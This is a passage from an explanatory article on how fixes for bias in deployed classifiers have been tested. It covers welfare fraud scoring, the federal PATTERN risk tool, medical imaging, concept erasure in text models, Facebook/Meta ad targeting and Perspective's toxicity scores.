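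Running the original model on the pilot's applications would separate these explanations. Lighthouse Reports compares the original model on the earlier applications with the reweighted model on the later ones, so both the model and the applicants changed. If the original model had also wrongly flagged more women and Dutch people in 2023, the applicants or the investigators would explain the change in who was wrongly flagged, whereas if it had still wrongly flagged more migrants, the new weights would explain it.

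Running the old model again would have taken almost no effort, but checking its answers would have taken more. It would have flagged some people whom the new model let through, and the city would have needed to examine those applications as thoroughly as the rest. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications alongside the model. The Pulitzer Center says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced them entirely. In that case, the model's decisions also couldn't be compared with human decisions on the same people.

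Amsterdam disclosed far more than most governments do. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of AI systems that public bodies use. One exception is a tool that the United States government is legally required to test for racial bias every year.

### A risk tool for federal prisoners

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Department of Justice to estimate each federal prisoner's risk of reoffending. The department does this with PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, which adds up points for items such as age, criminal record, conduct in prison and courses completed. Men and women have separate versions, as do predictions of any reoffending and of violent reoffending. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards release for every 30 days of approved programmes,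 or 15 days if their scores stay in the minimum or low risk range.

The Department of Justice published the first version in July 2019 and invited comments. In *The First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System* (2020), it announced changes that it attributed directly to the feedback. Reviewers then found errors in how the developers had coded and scored several items. The department rebuilt the tool and adopted version 1.3 in April 2022. That month the attorney general also moved the cut-offs between risk levels on the general tools, which cover any reoffending.

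The reviewers' main test for bias is whether people with the same score reoffend equally often whatever their race, much like the test researchers applied to the hospital risk score. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) concludes that the rebuilt tool, version 1.3, "neither exacerbated nor solved" the racial differences. This is better evidence than a single measurement because the reviewers had repeated the analysis on the original dataset for the older version and found much the same pattern. But the rebuilding mainly corrected mistakes, so it was not a targeted attempt to remove the bias.

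Moving the cut-offs reduced the difference in how many people of each race the tool rated as higher risk, but it could not affect the reviewers' test because it left every score unchanged. If Black men with 40 points reoffend less often than white men with 40 points, that remains true whether the government calls 40 points "low" or "medium".

The 2024 review covered 40,293 people who left federal prisons in the year ending September 2019. PATTERN came into use in January 2020, so the reviewers calculated each person's score afterwards from prison records. The table gives the results for men on the general tool. Reoffending here means a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years. The last column compares each group with white men who had the same score.

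| Group | Reoffended | False positive rate | False discovery rate | Detection rate | Reoffending at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.2% | 19% | 28% | 63% | – |
| Black | 50.0% | 41% | 34% | 77% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic | 42.3% | 23% | 34% | 61% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American | 72.4% | 41% | 17% | 75% | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian | 27.7% | 12% | 33% | 63% | 9.3 points lower |

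In Amsterdam, one group had the higher false positive rate and the other had the higher false discovery rate. Here both rates are higher for Black men than for white men, so a defender of the tool can't use one to offset the other. The impossibility result doesn't excuse the gaps either. The tool also catches a larger share of the Black men who go on to reoffend than of the white men who do. A higher cut-off for Black men would lower all three of their rates and could bring each one closer to the rate for white men. Many people would object to separate cut-offs by race, but for reasons other than mathematics.

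The tool has the same false positive rate, 41%, for Black and Native American men, but it overestimates risk for Black men and underestimates it for Native American men. The rate for Native American men is high because so many of them reoffend that the tool gives most of the group high scores, including the minority who don't reoffend. Anyone who looked only at the false positive rate would conclude that the tool was equally unfair to both groups, and might lower Native American men's scores even though the tool already underestimates their risk.

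A correction for one version of the tool would not carry over to the other either. On the violent version, Black men reoffended 4.9 percentage points more often than white men with the same score, while on the general version they reoffended less often. Subtracting a few points from every Black man's score would make the general version fairer and the violent version less fair.

The gaps have also changed while the tool stayed the same. The general version for women overestimated Black women's risk by 6.9 points among those released in the 2018 fiscal year and by 7.9 points among those released a year later. The overestimate for Black men also grew. The National Institute of Justice suggests that changing arrest rates may play a part. Those changes can't fully explain the result for Black women, because the tool already overestimated their risk in the data its developers used to build it.

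Arrests may be a biased label. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a tool trained on arrests will learn that bias. In September 2023, the prison bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to record reconvictions, which the government might then use as the training label. This would be the same kind of fix as replacing cost with illness in the hospital score, but convictions usually begin with an arrest, so the new label would have the same weakness. When the review came out, the institute did not know when the data would be ready.

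The next group, released from October 2019, would include the first people the tool had scored while they were in prison. The reviewers expected the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 to complicate the results, since both may have changed whom prisons released and whom police arrested.

### Medical images from other hospitals

Amsterdam and the US government each had one model and one stream of people. Researchers in medical imaging can test many models on patients from several hospitals, which makes it easier to see whether a model that is fair in one place stays fair in another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines models that had received a fix, unlike Schrouff and colleagues' skin model, which was less fair in Colombia than in the United States.

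Earlier research had shown that a model can infer a patient's demographic traits from a chest X-ray. A classifier trained to detect disease might use these traits as a shortcut, for example by raising its score whenever the lungs look old. The team looked for this in six collections of chest X-rays from around the world, and checked the results on images of skin and eyes. They compared groups by race, sex, age and combinations of these, first on images from the same source as the training data and then on images from elsewhere.

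The classifiers used demographic shortcuts. Training methods that correct for these shortcuts closed the gaps between groups at the original source with little loss of accuracy. At other hospitals, this fairness advantage often disappeared, and the model that had been fairest at the original source was not reliably the fairest. The models that were fairest at the other hospitals were often those that had encoded the least information about patients' demographic traits.

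An invented example suggests why. A classifier misses a disease in 20% of the women and 10% of the men who have it. Its developers retrain it until it misses 10% of cases in both sexes, which the new version does by recognising women's X-rays and raising their scores. A second hospital uses different scanners, and the old version would have missed 12% of cases in both sexes there. The new version still raises every woman's score by an amount that suited only the first hospital, so it misses 6% of cases in women and 12% in men, and causes more false alarms among healthy women. A classifier that carries no information about sex can't adjust scores by sex, so a change of hospital can't cause this problem, though it can cause others.

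Overcorrection in Amsterdam would have happened in a similar way, with a correction sized for one set of applicants and applied to another. Yang and colleagues could test for this because they kept each model fixed and changed only the patients. But hospitals don't all record diagnoses in the same way, so part of a change in the gap may come from the labels.

The finding is a problem for hospitals that buy a model. The developer can show that a fix worked on its own patients, and may well choose which version to sell on that basis, but those results are a poor guide to which version will be fairest for the hospital's patients. The hospital would have to test the versions on its own images, with enough patients from each group to detect a difference, and many hospitals won't have enough patients from small groups.

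## Experiments that delete the flagged words or attributes

The medical imaging models that stayed fairest at new hospitals were often those that encoded the least about patients' demographic traits. This seems to favour the kind of fix Amazon tried, removing the flagged words or attributes from the model. Amazon never published a comparison of its résumé models before and after the edit, but researchers have made such comparisons on biographies, word vectors, and an advertising tool that Facebook changed under a legal settlement.

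### How a model can recover a deleted word

Suppose managers used to rate women one star lower than equally qualified men, and a résumé scorer learns from those ratings. Half the applicants are women. The table gives invented figures for how often four items appear on their résumés.

| Item on the résumé | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| The word "women's" | 50% | 0% |
| Netball | 40% | 10% |
| One of a few colleges | 30% | 10% |
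| The verb "executed" | 25% | 50% |

The company deletes "women's" from every résumé and retrains the scorer. If the items are unrelated to one another within each sex, the odds from the remaining three can be multiplied. For a résumé that lists netball and one of the colleges and doesn't use "executed", the odds that it belongs to a woman are 40/10 × 30/10 × 75/50, or 18 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. A scorer that predicts the old ratings as accurately as possible will therefore take off 0.95 stars. A résumé with the opposite pattern has a 21% chance of belonging to a woman and loses 0.21 stars, although the two applicants are equally qualified.

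Averaged over all résumés, the deletion cut the gap between women and men by more than half, from 0.48 stars to 0.22. All of the improvement went to women who had used the word, who had been 0.74 stars behind men. Women who had not used it, the unflagged cases, were 0.22 stars behind both before and after the deletion.

### Biographies without names or pronouns

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, ran this kind of test on 397,340 English biographies from a web archive. Each biography opened by naming the person's occupation, one of 28 that included professor, surgeon and rapper, and the researchers trained classifiers to predict it from the rest of the text. They used three types of model, from one that records only which words appear to a neural network that processes the words in order. They trained each type twice, once on all of that text and once after deleting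 the person's first name and eleven pronouns and titles, such as "she", "his" and "Mrs".

With the full text, the simplest model recognised 71% of male surgeons as surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but 11.6% of those the model recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a list even more male than the profession. Across occupations, the smaller the share of women, the worse the classifiers did on women compared with men, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.86 depending on the model.

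Deleting the names and pronouns narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same. Some occupations still had very large gaps, and the correlation fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74. The deletion may have helped more than that fall suggests, because halving every gap would leave the correlation unchanged.

The researchers also checked whether the edited text still revealed gender. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, classifiers predicted gender correctly 65.5% or 68.2% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. The most predictive words included "women", "husband" and "mother". The neural network gave "women" more weight in predicting occupations when trained without the pronouns, which suggests that it was using the word as a substitute for them.

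De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the deletion to the curtain orchestras hang in front of musicians at auditions. Judges could still guess a musician's gender from the sound of their shoes, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask musicians to take their shoes off. Biographies have no similar fix, because too many words correlate with gender for anyone to delete them all.

The remaining gaps may not all come from proxies for gender. Men and women may specialise in different parts of the same occupation, and some specialities may be harder to recognise. The network also gave weight to "women" in occupations where it showed little or no gap. Being able to recover gender after the deletions is therefore a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't prove that a classifier is biased.

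De-Arteaga and colleagues took the network trained without pronouns and gave it biographies that still contained "she". This network put more weight on the word than the network trained with pronouns did, even though "she" had never appeared in its training data. The researchers attribute this to the network's word vectors, which carry information about words that are absent from the training data.

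### Word vectors without a gender direction

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Programs calculate these vectors from large collections of text, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a gender direction. The gender score of another word w is w · (he − she), calculated by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results.

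In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed setting this score to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition, which includes "nurse" but not "mother". Zhao and colleagues later trained new vectors that concentrated gender in the last number, which users could then drop. Both methods greatly reduced the score they targeted. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg tried to recover gender in other ways.

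Words can stay grouped as they were after their gender scores are removed, as a toy example with two numbers per word shows. Let "nurse" be (−0.5, 0.8), "receptionist" (−0.4, 0.7) and "captain" (0.5, −0.6), where the first number is the gender score. Setting the first number to zero leaves 0.8, 0.7 and −0.6, so "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by original score and used a program to sort them into two clusters, without giving it any information about gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict their original gender leaning and tested it on 4,000 others. The table shows how often the results matched the original gender scores.

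| Test | Bolukbasi's method: before | After | Zhao's method: ordinary vectors | New vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

These tests make recovery fairly easy because they use the most strongly gendered words. For the first method, the female list included "bra" and "breastfeeding" and the male list included "rookie" and "training camp", so a program could separate many such words by subject. But a similar pattern appeared among professions. Before the fix, professions with a higher male score had more male-leaning words among their nearest neighbours, with a correlation of 0.75 for the first method and 0.82 for the second. After the fix, the correlations were still 0.61 and 0.79.

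Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could learn to favour men from such cues while being "oblivious" to gender. They did not build one, so their results show that the information was available but not how much a classifier would use it.

### What newer erasure methods guarantee

Later researchers set a stricter goal, that no classifier of a given type could detect the erased concept. In *LEACE* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues achieved this for linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a vector by a weight and add up the results. They proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, as judged by the usual training penalties, exactly when every group has the same average vector. For gender, this means E[X | woman] = E[X | man], where X is the vector. This is because the average of a weighted sum depends only on the averages of the numbers that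 go into it. Their method makes the group averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible.

The guarantee doesn't cover other classifiers. Suppose one number in the vector is always −2 or 2 for women and −1 or 1 for men, with both values equally common within each group. Both groups average zero, but the square of the number is 4 for every woman and 1 for every man, and a neural network can learn to compute that square.

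Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested this on the biographies. After the best earlier erasure method they tried, nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender with accuracy 14 points above chance in one set-up and 8 points above in another. Their own method, Obliviator, changes the vectors in stages until such classifiers do little better than chance. This reduced accuracy in predicting occupations, though less with newer language models, whose vectors kept gender and occupation more separate. On social media posts, they also found that the decisions of classifiers built on the erased vectors treated writers of African-American English and Standard American English more equally. That is better evidence of reduced bias than a failure to predict gender, but it concerns the same attribute that the method had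 erased.

A classifier that researchers didn't try might recover the erased attribute even when the ones they tried score poorly. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove a guarantee against all classifiers under two conditions. The erased vector must be statistically independent of the attribute, and it must be possible to reconstruct the original exactly from the erased vector and the attribute. Their training procedure may not meet either condition. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is unrelated to the attribute. This is false for biographies, because knowing that someone is a surgeon makes it more likely that the person is a man.

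This kind of overlap forces a choice even for linear classifiers. Suppose 80% of the men in a dataset are surgeons and 20% are nurses, with the reverse for women. A score averages 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, whatever their sex. Men then average 0.8 and women 0.2, so the score gives information about sex. An eraser could equalise the averages by adding 0.3 to women's scores and subtracting 0.3 from men's. Men and women would both average 0.5, but the score would now differ by sex within each job. Female surgeons would average 1.3 and male surgeons 0.7, while female nurses would average 0.3 and male nurses −0.3.

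In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that if the task and the attribute are associated, no method can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each task label without destroying the linear signal for the task. When they applied *LEACE* to photographs of celebrities, the erased traits remained detectable within task labels for all four image models they tried. They were studying privacy, but the result also matters for fairness because the gaps in the biographies were between men and women in the same occupation. An auditor who checks only whether gender is predictable across the whole dataset could approve a model that still separates female surgeons from male ones. He, Li and colleagues propose erasing the attribute within each label instead, which leaves in place whatever the label itself reveals about the attribute.

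### A deployed test at Facebook

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let an advertiser upload a list of people and reach other users who resembled them. It worked as a classifier, sorting users into those similar enough to see the ad and everyone else. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and brokers exclude protected groups from seeing housing ads. They settled a year later, and Facebook agreed that for housing, job and credit ads the tool would ignore users' age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code and whom they were "interested in". It called the new version Special Ad Audiences.

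Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave the same lists of people to both tools and ran the same ad to the resulting audiences. They took the names from public voter records, so they knew each list's make-up. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people shown the ad with the old tool and 91.2% with the new one. When the list contained people aged 18 to 24, the average age was about 22 with either tool.

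Facebook didn't report the race of the people who saw an ad, so the researchers estimated how many North Carolina voters of known race each audience contained.

| List given to the tool | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Old | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | New | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Old | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | New | 10.4% | 35.8% |

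In this run, the new tool did not reduce the gap between Black and white voters for either list. In 20 repeats with fresh lists, the racial skew was slightly smaller with the new tool. These figures cover only a minority of each audience, because most members were not in the voter records. The settlement did not include race among the barred fields. It did bar ZIP code, which can stand in for race, but many other signals can too.

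Sapiezynski and colleagues did not think Facebook had built the tool incorrectly. It was meant to find people who behaved online like those on the list, and online behavior differs by gender and age. To see what this could mean for an employer, they uploaded millions of possible Facebook staff email addresses, about 11,000 of which matched real users, and advertised jobs to the audience the new tool produced. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the ad, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers.

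The deletion also didn't change Facebook's delivery algorithm, which decides which members of an advertiser's chosen audience see the ad. The researchers sent several job ads to one roughly balanced audience. Of the people shown an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence, 66% were men, while 72% of those shown an ad for supermarket jobs were women. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) describes other audits in which the delivery of housing and job ads skewed by race and gender even when the advertiser had targeted a balanced audience.

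### Correcting the audience directly

In June 2022 the U.S. government sued Meta, formerly Facebook, over both the audience tool and the delivery algorithm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of the year and to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed. Austin (2022), in *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness*, announced on Meta's behalf that it would also retire the tool for job and credit ads, ending the fix by deletion after about three years.

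Meta replaced the audience tool with the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which takes nearly the opposite approach by relying on information about users' gender and race. VRS measures who is seeing an ad and adjusts Meta's bids for showing it to different users. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, although the audience tool had been barred from using gender or ZIP code. The part of the system that sets the bids doesn't receive any individual's gender or race. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system meets its goal, the effect is the same as if it had used them.

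The settlement defines variance as ½ Σ |eᵍ − dᵍ|, where eᵍ is group g's share of recent ad views among people eligible to see the ad, and dᵍ is its share of the views of this ad. If men and women each account for half of those recent ad views but the views of this ad split 40 to 60, the variance is 10%. Meta must keep the variance for race at or below 10% on 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views.

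Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) carried out the first independent test in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran two copies of ads for things like hair products and golf, and labelled only one copy as a housing ad, which switches VRS on. In all 18 comparisons for race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. For gender, the variance was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 comparisons, so there was less to correct.

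Outsiders can't see the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with VRS. This weakens the test, because it almost guarantees that those ads will look close to the target. Still, Black users made up 60% to 65% of the hair product ad's audience without VRS and only 43% to 44% with it.

Meta had also promised to use VRS for job and credit ads, though the settlement did not require it. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users still made up 55% to 60% of its audience. VRS therefore worked where the government had set targets but did much less for job and credit ads.

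VRS also reduced the number of people each ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, the audience became more balanced, but fewer people in each group saw the ad. Imana and colleagues found that splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group than VRS did, and at a lower cost.

The official target could also miss large gaps because it counts ads rather than people. Imana and colleagues used political ads to estimate campaign sizes and calculated that Meta could exempt about 79% of all views by leaving out the largest 19% of ads. They did not find that Meta had done this. An outside reviewer had issued five compliance reports by the end of 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, but worked from figures that Meta supplied. Court oversight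 was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Meta Reaches Settlement Regarding Housing Ads*.

A fix that corrects measured outcomes can also correct for proxies that nobody has identified, which deleting words or attributes can't do. But it works only for groups whose outcomes are measured. The variance targets cover only gender and estimated race, although the government's lawsuit also alleged discrimination by religion, disability and family status.

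### What a partial reduction is worth

Deletion completely removes one kind of failure. When De-Arteaga and colleagues took first names out of the test biographies and swapped the pronouns and titles for those of the other gender, between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the model, or roughly 4,600 to 12,100 of 99,335 people. A classifier that never receives those words must give the same answer to two biographies that differ only in them, whether or not anyone has complained. In this case, deleting the words barely reduced accuracy. Deleting inputs also helped in the experiment on hospital risk scores, where a model without past spending and demographic details selected more patients who were about to be seriously ill.

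Even a modest reduction in the gender gap can matter if a person has to pass several classifiers in a row. Suppose three rounds of screening each recognise 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones, independently. A female surgeon's chance of getting through all three is 45% of a male surgeon's. If deleting pronouns halved the gap by raising the rate for women to 62.75%, her chance would be 69% of his.

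People may wrongly treat the deletion itself as proof of fairness. In August 2019 the US housing department proposed a rule for companies accused of using a discriminatory algorithm. According to Sapiezynski and colleagues, a company could defend itself by showing that the algorithm predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk, and that its inputs did not rely on close substitutes for protected traits. A list of inputs would not have revealed that Facebook's new tool could turn a list of women into an audience that was 91% female. Discovering this required testing the tool's results, and anyone running such a test needs to know the gender of the people in it.

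## Experiments that retrain on the flagged groups

Retraining on a flagged group gives a classifier more examples of whatever it got wrong, whereas deleting words takes information away. IBM and Microsoft said they had retrained their face analysis products this way, but disclosed too little for outsiders to isolate the effect. Google published much more about Perspective, its program for scoring online comments, including a comparison of the live product before and after the fix.

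### Harmless comments that scored as toxic

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017. Perspective scores each comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. Publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, *Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026).

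According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had tested the model and audited its human raters' labels, but users still found that it gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that named an identity. Jigsaw's slides, hosted by Data Council, list "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" with a score of 0.82. Fortune (2017) quoted a company statement that the technology would "naturally improve over time". ConceptNet's critical blog post *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google* describes a cruder response that left the scores unchanged but showed users the label "not toxic" for text scoring below a certain threshold.

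In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw traced the problem to the training data. They worked with 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about 9.6% of all comments were toxic, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic. A model could therefore classify most of them correctly by treating the word itself as an insult.

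The team added harmless sentences from Wikipedia articles until the toxic share of comments containing each of the most skewed words matched the average. If N comments contain a word, T of them are toxic and the average toxic share is p, this takes T/p − N new sentences. For "gay", that is 368/0.096 − 639, or about 3,200. In practice, the team balanced comments of different lengths separately and added 4,620 sentences for all the words together.

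The test of the fix used 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by putting about 50 identity words into templates such as "I hate all …" and "… people are just like everyone else". The original model, the fixed model and a control model were each trained ten times. The control's training data included 4,620 extra random sentences from Wikipedia articles, to check whether extra data of any kind would help.

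| | Original | Control | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment outscores harmless one, ordinary comments | 96.0% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| The same, template sentences | 95.2% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Spread in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Spread in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The spread is Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, where FPRₜ is the false positive rate for sentences containing word t and FPR is the rate for all template sentences. A sum over 50 words can't exceed 50, so the published totals presumably add up all ten training runs. If so, the typical word's false positive rate was about 15 points from the overall rate before the fix and 11 points after. The random sentences didn't help, so the choice of sentences mattered.

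The template sentences were new to the model, but the same team wrote the word list for both the fix and the test. Some words on the list received no extra sentences. They would have made a good test of whether the fix generalised, but the totals combine them with the rest.

### Before and after in the live product

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), also at Jigsaw, came closer to such a test in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. They tested Perspective's first version and its sixth, which included the fix, on the same sentences. The table, calculated from their results on template sentences, shows how harmless sentences containing each word ranked against sentences containing other words.

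| Word | Scored below a toxic sentence: before | After | Scored above another harmless sentence: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexual | 43% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| Gay | 57% | 84% | 98% | 97% |
| Lesbian | 67% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Transgender | 93% | 99% | 91% | 82% |
| Black | 99% | 100% | 76% | 82% |
| African American | 100% | 100% | 45% | 66% |

A model without bias would score near 100% in the first pair of columns and 50% in the second. The fix greatly reduced the worst confusions, although a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than almost any other harmless sentence. In the second pair of columns, the figures for sentences with "black" and "African American" rose further from 50%. These figures are rankings, so part of the rise could come from falling scores for other words. A sensible threshold would still have separated these simple sentences from toxic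 ones.

For a harder test, Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million real comments and had people record which groups 450,000 of them mentioned. On comments shorter than 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of its new data, the sixth version did better for most groups. The exceptions included Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

Black people were nevertheless among the groups with the strongest bias on real comments. Dixon and colleagues' word counts help explain why the fix left them out. "Black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, so only about 11% of comments with the word were toxic, close to the average. Counting words had revealed the problem with "gay" but not the one with "black", which also has many uses unrelated to people.

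This is unusually direct evidence for the spot-fix hypothesis, because the same test covered both versions and included both groups the fix had targeted and groups it hadn't. Jigsaw may have changed other things over five updates, however, so the comparison can't isolate the fix's effect. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. The fix may not have generalised to longer comments, but those comments had also shown less bias before the fix.

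### Dialect and disability

The added sentences trained Perspective to distinguish mentions of gay people from insults. They gave it little training on African American English, a dialect in which some words that outsiders find offensive are harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) includes an example in which Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% but gave 95% to a version in the dialect with the same meaning.

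Most of their results concern classifiers they trained themselves, without Jigsaw's fix. One of these wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. A program had inferred the dialect from the words in each tweet.

Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective in December 2018. In two collections of tweets gathered to study abuse, the correlation between toxicity scores and African American English was 0.31 and 0.45. In two collections of more ordinary tweets, it was about 0.05, so the bias seems to depend heavily on the kind of tweet. They don't name the version of Perspective they used. The sixth version was the latest by March 2019 and may already have been live when they ran their test.

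Part of the problem lay in the labels. Sap and colleagues asked people to rate tweets in the dialect, and in 42.5% of the ratings, they judged that the tweet could offend someone. When the instructions identified the dialect, this fell to 33.1%. Adding harmless sentences from Wikipedia can correct a shortage of harmless examples, but it leaves raters' misjudgements in the training data, so a fix for the dialect would also have to change the labels.

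Bias against disability terms is closer to the original complaint because these terms also describe groups of people. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google (2020) report in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* that Perspective gave "I am a tall person" a toxicity score of 0.03, "I am a blind person" 0.39, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. Dixon and colleagues' test list had included "blind" and "deaf" but not mental illness.

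The likely cause is that, in the comments Jigsaw released in 2019, 21% of those mentioning mental illness were toxic, compared with 8% overall. Comments mentioning mental illness also contained unusually many words about guns, homelessness and drugs.

Hutchinson and colleagues then took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with a phrase for a disabled person. Phrases that disability organisations recommend raised Perspective's score by an average of 0.007, and phrases they advise against raised it by 0.057. The short example sentences therefore exaggerate how much a mention of disability affects ordinary comments. The researchers don't state which version of Perspective they tested either, but they accessed another Google model for the same study in May 2019, so the version they used had probably received the fix.

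Neither study compared versions, so neither can tell us whether the fix reduced these biases a little, left them alone or made them worse.

### Retests from 2021 to 2026

Later tests also found problems in cases similar to the flagged one. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2021 study of tweets by prominent American drag queens, which found that many of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often insult each other playfully, and teaching a model that "gay" can be harmless doesn't help it recognise a friendly insult.

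*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) is the newest broad test of Perspective, and also covers four other moderation services, all tested between March and August 2024. One of its measures is the chance that a hateful comment scores higher than a harmless one in a sample that mixes comments about a group with an equal number of random comments. The table shows Perspective's results on three collections of text.

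| Group discussed | Longer online comments | Short, openly hateful or harmless posts | Partly machine-written text with veiled hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino people | 98% | – | 72% |
| Disabled people | 95% | – | 82% |
| Women | 94% | 89% | 90% |
| Jewish people | 93% | 90% | 81% |
| Asian people | 91% | 76% | 85% |
| Muslims | 89% | 90% | 86% |
| Black people | 87% | 77% | 75% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 86% | 89% | 73% |

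Black people, for whom the first fix had added nothing, are among the three worst-served groups in every column. Most other groups' rankings depend on the text. Perspective did best on comments about Latino people in the first collection and worst in the third, so an audit with a single collection could easily have picked the wrong group.

Perspective can get a low figure even when it flags few harmless comments. In the third collection, it flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of hateful ones, the opposite of the failure that users had reported. An earlier test found no systematic bias against particular groups, but it didn't cover dialects or veiled hate.

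Jigsaw also kept retraining Perspective without announcing every change. According to the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues, one team rescored the same texts with a later version and found that 49% fewer were labelled toxic. A later drop in the score for a sentence about gay people could therefore reflect lower scores overall. Retraining also didn't make scores consistent across languages. By 2021, Perspective gave an abusive English word a score of 0.97 and its Hindi equivalent 0.10.

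Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. The reviewers have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts, but unless Jigsaw releases the old models, nobody will be able to test them on new sentences. Other moderation models remain, and some have similar problems. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested one called toxic-bert and found that it scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity as text in standard American English. Ghimire doesn't say whether that model had received any fix for bias.

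### Two shortcuts in one picture

Real products change in too many ways for outsiders to tell what a fix did. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by building UrbanCars, a set of pictures with two shortcuts of known strength.

The classifier must decide whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The team pasted each car onto a background, such as an alley or a forest road, and put another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. In the test pictures, the background and the object are unrelated to the type of car.

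If the background stands for a reported bias and the object for an unreported one, the pictures show how fixing the reported bias affects the unreported one. The team tried several kinds of retraining.

Group-robust training sorts the training pictures into groups and minimises the largest group's average penalty, max over g of E[J(f(x), y) | g], where g is a group and "largest" refers to the penalty, not the group's size. Ordinary training minimises the average over all pictures. During training, the method gives more weight to groups with a high penalty. It needs a group label for every training picture, so somebody must name the harmed group in advance. A simpler method discards pictures until all the groups are the same size, and needs the same labels.

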